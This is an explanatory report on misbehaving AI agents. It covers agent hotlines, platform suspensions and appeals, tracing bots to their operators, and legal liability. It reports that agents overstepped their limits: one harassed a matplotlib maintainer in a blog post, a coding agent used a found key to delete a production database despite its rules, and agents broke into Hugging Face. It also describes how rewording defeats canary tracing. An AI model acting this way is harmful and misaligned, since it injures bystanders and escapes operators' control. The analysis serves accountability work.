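Another way to find misbehaving agents is to let other agents report them. Two new hotlines accept such reports, according to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (16 September 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and an outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack, also lists a hotline for AIs to contact him and asks people not to use it. He publishes encryption keys beside the address so that an agent can check who it is writing to.

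Models sometimes report wrongdoing. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* describes an experiment in which Simon Willison gave models evidence of fraud and an email tool, and nearly all of them contacted the authorities. Outside an experiment like this, an agent busy with its own work might not notice another agent's misbehaviour, or might not have permission to write to outsiders.

Many other agents can be potential witnesses to a bot's attack. For example, about 500 of the agents that used the improvised message board at OpenAI didn't join the attack on Hugging Face. But none of the sources cited here documents a case in which an agent's report to a hotline led anyone to stop a bot.

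The people who receive a report may not know who wrote it. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published two emails whose senders described themselves as autonomous agents. When a reader suggested that a person might be pretending, Schneier agreed this was possible, though both emails read to him like AI writing. Recipients can often check a report's claims without knowing who sent it. If a report claims that FernFinder is posting malicious links, for example, moderators can look at the links.

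Wei and Heim list choices that designers of any system for reporting AI incidents have to make, including who may report, who receives the reports and whether reporters can stay anonymous. Anonymity would be risky if a platform suspended accounts based on a report alone, because anyone could run a hundred agents to accuse a rival. An honest agent can also be wrong, or be a party to the dispute, as TomWikiAssist was when it complained about an editor. A platform should therefore treat a hotline report as a reason to investigate.

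### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

Even a careful platform will suspend some accounts by mistake. If 1% of Reddit's account removals were mistaken, it would wrongly remove 1,000 accounts a day. The real error rate may be higher or lower, but a platform of that size needs a routine way to correct its errors.

An operator can correct a mistake more easily if the platform explains its decision. One of the emails Schneier published lists the sites that had turned its sender away. A server in the Lemmy network of discussion sites deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old, and recorded that reason. Hacker News, a technology forum, let the sender register but hid its posts from other readers, according to the email. An operator could respond to the Lemmy decision by waiting a week, but might not notice that Hacker News had hidden the posts.

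Another complaint in the email is that sites refuse agents that declare themselves to be AI just as they refuse those that don't, which rewards concealment. Reddit's label at least gives declared bots a recognised status on the site.

Platforms have a reason to keep their detection methods secret, because a spammer who learns what triggered a suspension can avoid it next time. The European Union's Digital Services Act is meant to accommodate both this concern and users' need for an explanation. It requires a platform to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes or hides a post, or suspends an account, for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule or law it is based on, any use of automation and the ways to challenge it. A platform doesn't have to provide one if it has no electronic contact details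 for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume commercial material. The exception for commercial material would cover some spam bots, but not an orphaned FernFinder that posts politely.

The Act also requires online platforms to accept complaints about these decisions free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a platform can't leave it entirely to software. Users can take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decision doesn't bind either side. Small companies are generally exempt from the rules on complaints and outside bodies but still have to give reasons. A small gardening forum in the EU might owe Maria an explanation but not a formal appeal.

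These duties affect how a forum should write its rules. A belief that nobody controls a bot is a weak ground for suspension if the terms never required anyone to control it. The forum could require each bot to have an operator who answers messages within two days and can stop the bot on request. The forum could then cite a specific breach and tell Maria how to fix it.

The forum must also check that an appeal comes from the operator, which it can do by phoning Maria's registered number. It can then put the bot's posts back in the review queue and run the stop-order test. If the bot stayed silenced, Maria would have no way to show that she can stop it.

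### One incident from alarm to restoration

In this invented incident, someone logs in to FernFinder's account with a stolen password and creates a new key. Maria is alive, and her own copy of the bot is still running.

| Time | What happens | What the forum does |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:10 | FernFinder posts its second shop link in a row, which sets off the alarm | A moderator saves the account's posts and login records and finds that someone created a key on Sunday night |
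| 09:30 | Nobody knows yet whether the key is Maria's | Moderators hold the bot's posts for review, leave Maria a phone message and email her the reasons |
| 13:00 | The queue contains four more adverts, all sent with the new key, and one fern answer sent with the old key | They publish the fern answer and keep the adverts hidden |
| 18:30 | Maria answers a second call, logs in to her personal account and says the new key isn't hers | They ask her to save the agent's files and shut it down |
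| 19:25 | Another advert arrives, 40 minutes after Maria shut down her server | They see that it came from a hosting company she has never used, cancel both keys and end all open sessions |
| Tuesday 09:00 | A program keeps trying to post with the cancelled key | They send the hosting company the times, texts and network address, and warn another gardening site about the shop links |
| 15:00 | Maria changes her password and finds no planted text in the agent's instructions or memory | They issue one new key and leave the review queue on |
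| Wednesday 10:00 | Maria restarts the bot, and fern answers reach the queue that afternoon | They publish the answers |
| Thursday 10:00 | Maria stops the bot at a time the moderators chose | They watch for submissions for 24 hours and see none |
| Friday 10:00 | Maria restarts the bot, and a fern answer arrives at noon | They close the queue, tell Maria the case is over and message the members who saw the adverts |

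The advert at 19:25 is strong evidence because it arrived after an authenticated stop order. It could still have come from a copy of the bot that Maria had forgotten, so the moderators checked the network address before concluding that someone else was using the account. They did not need to suspend the account. If the thief had also sent members private messages with links to a fake payment page, the moderators should have suspended it at once, even though they could no longer have tested it.

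If Maria never answered, the forum could hold the adverts in the queue for the two days its rules allow her, then cancel the keys, suspend the account and send the reasons to her registered address. It would keep the records and accept a complaint for six months. An heir who came forward in that time could take over the registration and go through the same pause and restart. If nobody did, the forum would close the account permanently, but Maria's server would keep starting FernFinder every 30 minutes for as long as someone paid the bill.

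## Tracing a bot's actions to a person

Someone usually pays for the server a bot runs on, and an investigator may be able to identify that person by following the payment, but they may not be responsible for the harm. The person who pays for FernFinder's server may not have written its instructions, and the person who wrote them may not have ordered the harmful post.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use the term "thin" identification for tying each AI action to a human. They compare it with the rules that make banks check who their customers are. They think this identification has to come before any decision about which human is liable.

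### The chain of records

Suppose FernFinder's operator never registered it, and the bot publishes a false accusation against a forum member. An investigator would start with the post and move from one record to the next. The table follows US practice because many of the companies involved are American.

| Link | Who holds the record | How long it may last | What opens it | How the chain breaks |
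|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | Platform | Until someone deletes it | Nothing, if it is public | Someone edits or deletes it |
| Account | Platform | Usually as long as the account exists | Subpoena | A false name, or a stolen account |
| Credential | Platform | Varies | Court order or warrant for full access logs | Several people or programs share one key |
| Network address | Platform, then the internet or hosting company | Varies, often months | Subpoena for one moment, court order for a full log | A proxy hides the real address |
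| Host | Cloud company | Files may disappear when the rental ends | Subpoena for the customer's name, warrant for the files | The host is abroad, or is the operator's own computer |
| Model provider | AI company | Often 30 days for prompts and replies | Subpoena for account details, warrant for the text | Several providers, or a downloaded model |
| Payment | Bank or card company | Usually years | Subpoena | A stolen card or a shell company |
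| Person | The person and their devices | Until they delete the files or forget | Testimony or a search warrant | The person has died, or denies everything |

Under GitHub's *Guidelines for Legal Requests of User Data*, what an investigator can learn depends on the type of legal order. With a subpoena, GitHub can release the names, email addresses and billing details on an account, and the network address behind a particular event. It releases full access logs only with a warrant or a court order, and the court order requires specific facts showing that the logs matter to a criminal investigation. Private content requires a search warrant, so if an operator keeps an agent's instruction file in a private repository, the police may be able to get it from GitHub, but the victim of a nasty post can't.

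Even a successful subpoena may reveal little about who runs a bot. GitHub's *Terms of Service*, in force since April 2026, require a human to set up each automated account and make its owner "ultimately responsible" for what it does. But a free account needs only a valid email address, and a real name is optional, so the investigator may have to subpoena the email provider as well.

Legal requests can also take longer than providers keep their records. GitHub asks for at least two weeks to look into a request. If a court takes three weeks to authorise the subpoena, at least five weeks will pass before the investigator has even an email address. By then, a model provider that keeps prompts and replies for 30 days will have deleted them.

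US government agencies can ask a company to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a legal order, though Anthropic notes that such a request alone doesn't require it to disclose anything. A private victim can only ask companies to keep their records, and should write to every likely company at once instead of waiting for one to identify the next.

Governments regularly ask OpenAI for data about its users. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) allows disclosure only in response to valid legal process or in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for details such as names and payment records, and disclosed data in 146 cases. It received 620 such requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. These figures don't show how many requests concerned agents.

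Tracing a bot across borders adds another step. When a foreign government wants data about a user, GitHub refers that government to the US Department of Justice, which checks the request against US law and can then obtain an order. An American investigator faces the same problem if the bot's host is abroad.

The records can also lead an investigator to the wrong person. If a thief posted through Maria's account, the registration and payment records lead to Maria. The network address behind the post may lead elsewhere, so the investigator should check that every record fits the time of the post. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent's owner may also have died or hidden behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks.

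Arbel and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which agents from several companies work together to improve a home's internet connection and end up using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection. The investigators can't trace the connection to a person because they don't know which agent to start from.

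### Marking what the agent reads

Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can trace individual incidents with existing methods. But they worry that these methods won't work if agents cause incidents faster than people can investigate them, because each case needs its own investigation across several companies. They propose a quicker way to reach the model provider's records.

An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker, or "canary", where the agent will read it. On the gardening forum, this could be a question about a fern labelled KX-7Q42. The investigator notes when FernFinder reads the question, then asks model providers to search their log entries from around that time for the label. A match identifies the account that paid for the model call.

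In the researchers' tests, this search found every code planted in a conversation. An operator can try to avoid detection by having software reword everything before it reaches the model, which destroys the code. To detect such operators, the researchers use a secret combination of ordinary features, such as a writer's mood or habits of speech, and the provider looks for sessions that contain enough of them.

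When each conversation contained five features and a match required at least three, the method found 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. General rewording cut the detection rate to 83.1%. An operator who knew all 30 possible features and rewrote each one that appeared cut it to 19.2%. Using more features made the method harder to defeat, and the rewriting also removed names and numbers that an agent might need.

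The false matches matter because a large provider handles many sessions at once. If 10,000 were active during the search, a 1.5% error rate would produce about 150 wrong matches as well as the right one. A stricter version, which uses nine features and requires at least six to match, would produce about 20 wrong matches, but it found only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a shortlist for people to review. Their test conversations were synthetic, so error rates on real ones may differ.

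The method works only while the bot is still reading new material, and it identifies an account rather than a person. The account may be enough for a forum that only needs the posts to stop, because the provider can warn or suspend its customer without telling the forum who the customer is.

### How a court can identify an anonymous operator

In the United States, a person harmed by an anonymous post can sue its author as "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena the platform. GitHub's policy is to send the user a copy of the subpoena first, unless the law forbids it. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before disclosing data in civil cases, where this is legal and appropriate. The user can then ask the court to block the subpoena, often anonymously and through a lawyer.

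This notice protects legitimate critics, but it also gives a dishonest operator time to wipe a server, which is another reason to ask early for records to be preserved.

The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, and some people sue only to learn a critic's name. Courts therefore examine the case before they order a company to identify anyone. They have no single national test, but two state decisions have been especially influential. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required the person suing to:

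1. try to notify the anonymous speaker and allow time for a reply
2. identify the exact statements complained of
3. state a valid legal claim
4. produce evidence for each part of that claim
5. show that the strength of the case and the need for the name outweigh the speaker's right to anonymity

The company that sued in that case failed to show that the posts had harmed it, so the speaker stayed anonymous. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court dropped the final balancing step. It required the plaintiff to notify the speaker and present enough evidence to survive a request to end the case before trial, except on facts the plaintiff couldn't know without the speaker's name.

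English courts can make a *Norwich Pharmacal* order, named after a 1974 case, which requires a company that has become involved in someone else's wrongdoing, even innocently, to disclose information. The applicant must show that there was arguably a wrong and that they need the information, and the court considers whether disclosure would be proportionate.

These tests were developed for people who wrote their own words. An operator who says nobody ordered a post is also saying it wasn't their speech, which weakens their claim to protection as its speaker. But someone may deliberately use an agent to publish opinions they are afraid to sign. None of the sources cited here reports a court ruling on how the tests apply to an agent's operator.

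### Ownership, instructions and orders

A court order may reveal who owned an account without revealing who caused a post. Suppose a bot called FernFinder posts a false accusation. A garden centre owns the bot's account, Maria wrote its instructions, and a timer started the run that produced the post. An investigator who looked only at the account would identify the garden centre but miss that Maria wrote the instructions and that nobody ordered the post.

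Registration, payment and login records are the best evidence of who owns a bot, but the owner may not be the person who instructed it. GitHub's terms, for example, allow several people to direct one automated account. The bot may also have written some of its own instructions. To find out who gave the instructions, an investigator needs the messages people sent to the bot and the history of its instruction file, showing who or what changed each line.

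To find out whether anyone ordered the accusation, the investigator needs the transcript of the session that produced it. A message from Maria asking for a post about that member would be strong evidence of an order. If a timer started the session, and there is no such message in it or in the earlier sessions it drew on, that would be strong evidence that nobody ordered the accusation.

### The MJ Rathbun case

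In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new code contributions. The maintainers had also reserved the task for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. It later published an apology.

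Nobody claimed the agent at first. On his site, The Shamblog, Shambaugh invited the operator to contact him, anonymously if they wished. He asked them to prove ownership by sending him a unique code and posting the same code from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the person had access to the account, but not who had instructed the agent.

Public GitHub records showed that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept up this activity for so long, so software must have been doing most of the work, but an operator could still have typed an order in a minute. Shambaugh accepted in an interview with Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that someone might have steered the agent for part of the time, though not all of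 it.

The operator eventually came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment". By the operator's account, the agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts and managed most of its own schedule. The operator sent it short messages such as "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to reply without asking.

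The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. In the denial, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say", presumably leaving out a "not". After the agent reported the complaints, the operator replied only "you should act more professional".

The operator also released the agent's instruction file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, to defend free speech and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. The file also included an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech were added or changed. The agent had published a copy that matched except that it lacked the last few lines.

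### Shambaugh's probabilities

The Shamblog gives Shambaugh's estimates for three explanations, with the evidence for each.

| Explanation | Probability | Main evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without an order or approval | 75% | The 59 hours of activity; long posts produced too quickly for a person; an AI writing style unlike the operator's; the instruction file; the operator's denial; an apology and no further attacks | Much of this would look the same if the operator had typed one order |
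| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An anonymous and unverifiable account; the ability to message the agent throughout; a six-day wait before coming forward; a half-hearted apology; a possible wish for attention | No record of an order |
| A person posed as an AI | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; a figure from a study of Moltbook | The length and speed of the activity |

The 75% covers two possibilities, and Shambaugh doesn't give a separate figure for each. The operator may have written a combative instruction file, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. The misspelled lines suggest a human author, while other lines read like AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two.

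His evidence against a human impostor is strong, but his evidence that nobody gave an order is weaker. The speed, the writing style and the 59 hours are about equally likely whether or not the operator typed an instruction. Willison noted at the time that an operator could easily prompt a bot to do this while staying in full control.

The only remaining evidence for choosing between the explanation Shambaugh put at 75% and the one he put at 20% is the denial, the instruction file and the agent's later behaviour. The denial and the file both come from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their part. The agent wrote on GitHub that corrective guidance came only after the incident, but in the same comment it seemed to say that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh sensibly put little weight on the comment. His ordering of the explanations is reasonable, but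 the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 75%.

The Moltbook figure doesn't support the 5%. Shambaugh's post says a study estimated that 54% of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots", though it adds that this might include people prompting their agents. In the study, by Li, 54% is the share of classified accounts that posted at irregular times. Li didn't test whether people were posing as bots, and states that the method can't distinguish malicious manipulation from an operator's harmless testing.

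Without that figure, the case for an impostor rests on the attack's novelty. But OpenClaw had only recently come into wide use, so a new kind of incident isn't surprising.

### The records that would settle it

The most useful missing record is the model provider's log from the hours before the attack appeared. It could show what the instruction file contained at the time and any order the operator gave. It would also be harder for the operator to fake than a file released a week later.

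Because the operator had switched between several companies' models, an investigator would have to find the right company, or combine logs from more than one. A company that kept its logs for 30 days would have deleted the relevant ones by mid-March.

Investigators could answer the same question from the agent's transcripts if the operator kept them unaltered. A dated history of the instruction file, which Shambaugh requested, would help show whether a person or the agent added the combative lines, but not whether the operator also ordered the attack in a message.

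Shambaugh told Weiss that finding the operator would mean subpoenaing GitHub, then Google, and then following whatever turned up. He also said he didn't consider the post libellous. If he was right, a defamation claim would probably have failed the *Dendrite* and *Cahill* tests, and a court might have refused to help identify the operator. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them, to avoid a witch hunt.

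### Whether MJ Rathbun was out of control

A platform can more easily establish whether the operator could control the agent than who ordered the attack. The operator could know what the agent was doing, because it reported to them and kept a public blog. They could also post to the blog themselves. They could change the agent's instructions and sent it a correction, though there is little evidence of how well that worked. The agent's GitHub account became inactive soon after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, which suggests that the operator could stop it.

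MJ Rathbun was therefore probably an unsupervised bot rather than one out of its operator's control. If the operator secretly ordered the attack, they had more control than they admitted. If a person posing as an AI wrote it, no bot was out of control. The operator left the bot running for six days after the attack appeared and hasn't explained why.

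## Legal responsibility for harm done by a bot

Knowing who operates a bot doesn't determine who has to pay for the harm the bot does. Suppose FernFinder writes on the gardening forum that Joan, a member who runs a small nursery, knowingly sells diseased ferns. The accusation is false, and Joan loses customers. She could try to sue Maria, the companies behind the bot's software, or the forum, and would have to prove something different against each. The rules below are mainly those of the United States and the European Union as of early December 2026.

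### Why Joan can't sue the bot

Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company that can own property and appear in court, can be a defendant. The Lyon Firm, an American law firm that represents injured people, points out that an AI has no legal personhood, no assets and no capacity to form the state of mind that criminal law usually requires. A judge could order someone to delete FernFinder, but the order would bind that person, not the bot.

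Legislatures created legal personhood for companies and could extend it to AI agents. That wouldn't help Joan unless the bot also had money or insurance, and it might help Maria avoid paying.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking a full-price flight. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

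### Negligence

Joan's most obvious claim against a careless operator is negligence. She would have to prove that Maria owed her a duty of care, that Maria fell short of it, that this caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind.

Legal responsibility depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable. Courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have expected that kind of harm. Even if Maria couldn't have predicted a post about Joan, the harm would count as foreseeable if a careful person would have expected an unwatched agent to make damaging false claims about somebody.

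The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warns that courts may struggle here, because systems that learn can behave in ways their developers and users can't foresee. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, by contrast, expects jurors to treat unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. Monroy is probably right about common failures. Language models are well known for stating falsehoods, so an operator can hardly claim to be surprised by one. If FernFinder had broken into a seed company's server to look up a fern, Maria could more plausibly say she hadn't foreseen it.

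Joan also has to show what Maria should have done differently. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution when

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose Maria could have prevented a 1% yearly chance of a $30,000 loss by holding back every post that named a person, at a cost of $100 a year in her time. The expected loss is $300 a year, so she should have done it. Reading every post about ferns might cost her $2,000 a year and prevent little more harm, so the formula wouldn't require it. Courts rarely have such figures, but the comparison explains why they expect more care from the operator of a bot that can do more damage.

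Joan may not need to explain how the software went wrong. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, who argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the car's data. The comparison is less useful for a bot that makes one false statement among thousands of good ones, since even a careful operator's bot might do that.

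Several people may have been careless in the same incident. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa reports that the agent had a problem with its credentials, found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database and its backups in about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the key allowed it to delete everything, and the cloud provider's system didn't ask anyone to confirm. A rental business that lost its bookings could argue that PocketOS failed to take reasonable care by relying on written rules when it could have kept the key out of the agent's reach.

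The Lyon Firm's *Who Is Legally Liable When an AI Agent Makes a Mistake?* distinguishes negligent deployment from negligent supervision. Negligent deployment includes giving an agent a high-stakes role without enough testing. Negligent supervision means failing to monitor the agent and catch harmful patterns. Maria could be liable for negligent supervision even if she tested FernFinder thoroughly in March.

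If Maria and everyone else involved took every sensible precaution and FernFinder still posted the accusation, Joan could not recover damages for negligence and would bear the loss herself. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

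The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*, it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Because it covers anyone who "used" the AI, it applies to a hobbyist like Maria as well as to the company that trained her model.

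The ban still allows a defendant to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Maria can't argue that the agent did it and she didn't, but she can argue that nobody could have expected it to accuse anyone, or that a thief had taken it over. The argument about foreseeability may rest on the same facts as the banned one, so judges will have to work out how to tell them apart.

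Joan also still has to prove every part of her claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the banned defence, so the statute mostly settles a question that courts might have decided the same way. Its practical value may be in cases that never reach trial, because a company can no longer use the argument to frighten a claimant into a low settlement.

### Responsibility for an agent's acts

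Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, however careful the employer was. The injured person has to show that the employee committed a wrong, that the defendant was the employer and that the act fell within the scope of the work. If the rule covered AI agents, Joan wouldn't have to prove that Maria was careless.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted in Willison (2026), want the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, they argue, a company that replaced its writers, lawyers or doctors with AI would save money and also escape liability for the AI's mistakes.

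The argument about incentives is good, but the legal doctrine doesn't fit bots well. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Vicarious liability also normally requires a wrong by the employee, and a court can't ask whether FernFinder knew its accusation was false.

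It can also be unclear what an agent was authorized to do. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The firm also asks who should be liable when an agent exceeds its authority because of a software error or manipulation by an outsider. An employer can often escape liability for what an employee does for their own purposes. If the same exception applied to operators, they could escape liability for harm done by an agent that was out of control.

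Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), prefers to call agents tools. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he said that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, reporting from the recording). According to Brinsa, Ferguson promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. He added that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told.

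That isn't true of every incident. PocketOS's agent broke its written rules, and many of OpenAI's agents tried hard to get around an instruction to use only one specified weakness. But a company can be responsible for a tool that malfunctions, so Ferguson's legal argument doesn't depend on the claim about audit trails.

His remarks also describe how he wants to enforce existing law, and no new statute or court ruling supports them. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service whose AI could produce fake reviews. He argued that a provider breaks the law only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product unlawfully. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. Together, his positions place more responsibility on the person directing an agent than on a company that merely provided its capabilities. But the FTC polices businesses,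 so it is unlikely to help Joan with a complaint about one hobbyist's bot.

### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. The European Union's new rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly cover software and apply to products that come onto the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. National governments have until 9 December to put the directive into their own law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

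The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Several provisions make this easier to prove for complicated software:

- Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
- If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
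- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption.

According to the preamble of the EU directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A third party's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so if a thief hijacks an agent through a security defect, the victim can still recover the full amount from the agent's manufacturer. But manufacturers aren't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence that could matter for AI.

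Joan's claim would probably fail because the directive doesn't cover the kind of harm she suffered. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but the directive doesn't cover damage to a reputation or purely financial losses. A member whose family photos FernFinder had destroyed would have a better case.

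Joan would also have trouble finding a manufacturer to hold liable. Maria runs the bot as a hobby and doesn't supply it to anyone. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which might protect OpenClaw's developers. The company that sells access to the model is the most likely candidate, but Joan would have to show that the defect was in the model rather than in Maria's instructions.

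In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped people who sue over carelessness. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes.

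In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts are still deciding whether it covers AI. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer, as UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports. The court did not find that the chatbot was defective. The proposed AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems nationally, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

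### Strict liability

Some activities are so dangerous that whoever engages in them has to pay for the resulting harm, even without carelessness or a defect. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. The injured person has to show that the defendant engaged in the activity and that the harm came from the danger that makes the activity exceptional. American courts consider, among other things, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, so Hawthorne's worry about negligence is also an argument for strict liability.

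Courts are unlikely to treat running a plant-identification bot as an abnormally dangerous activity, the category that includes blasting with dynamite. Running an agent built to attack computer networks would more plausibly qualify, but judges have been reluctant to add activities to the category, so any change will probably come from legislatures.

Representative Lori Trahan published a draft bill in October 2026 that would hold AI developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of AI, has written a model bill that would impose strict liability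 on developers of the most advanced AI models.

Supporters of strict liability argue that developers would make their models safer before release if they had to pay for every harm. But a developer can't control everything a stranger does with its model, and Maria chose FernFinder's instructions, tools and level of supervision. Strict liability for developers alone would give her no extra reason to be careful. Extending it to operators would give her one, but might drive out harmless bots whose owners can't afford insurance. The Trump administration prefers existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", but he didn't explain how current law would hold creators liable when they had been careful.

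### Contract terms

Moltbook's original terms made AI agents responsible for their own posts. In March 2026, a few days after Meta bought the site, new terms made users responsible instead and stated that "AI agents are not granted legal rights". DigitalToday reported the change, citing Business Insider.

The old rule held the bot responsible, but a bot can't pay, apologise or appear in court. Under the new rule, Moltbook can close the account of a user who breaks it and might be able to recover money from them. To win a contract claim, Moltbook would have to prove that the user agreed to the terms, broke them and caused it a loss.

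If a Moltbook agent defames Joan and she has never used the site, she hasn't agreed to its terms, so they can't take away any right she has to sue Moltbook. They also don't by themselves give her a claim against the agent's owner. A court will decide who is responsible under the general law, whatever the site and its users have agreed between themselves. The terms might still help her as evidence, because an owner who accepted them can't easily claim to have believed that nobody had to watch the agent.

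A law firm quoted by PYMNTS warns that contracts between businesses don't bind consumers or regulators either, and that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that in practice designed or controlled the agent. The EU's new directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

### Crimes that require intent

A prosecutor usually has to prove both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. If Maria orders FernFinder to break into a rival's account, the bot is only her tool. The case is harder when an agent does something criminal that nobody ordered. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, has warned that current law might then hold nobody liable, even if a person who did the same thing would be guilty of a crime.

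The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has a provision on recklessness. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might be liable under this provision if it turns off a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. That would describe OpenAI's test before the Hugging Face intrusion.

But recklessness in that provision applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must still prove that someone *intentionally* accessed a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI's staff didn't know that their agents were inside Hugging Face. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that this requirement makes hacking laws poorly suited to agents.

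Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris. His self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. Morris had written the program to get into other people's machines, so the case is a strong precedent against someone who builds an agent to break in but a weak one if the agent does so unexpectedly.

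In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump directed prosecutors to give priority to hacking cases that involve AI, but the order can't change what they have to prove. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion. In March, a federal court had granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged in to users' Amazon accounts, but Perplexity had designed the agent to do that. Enterprise DNA (2026), a business website, describes a later ruling as making the deployer responsible for an agent's actions, but its summary is written for business customers and is weak evidence of what the court held.

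### Two early cases

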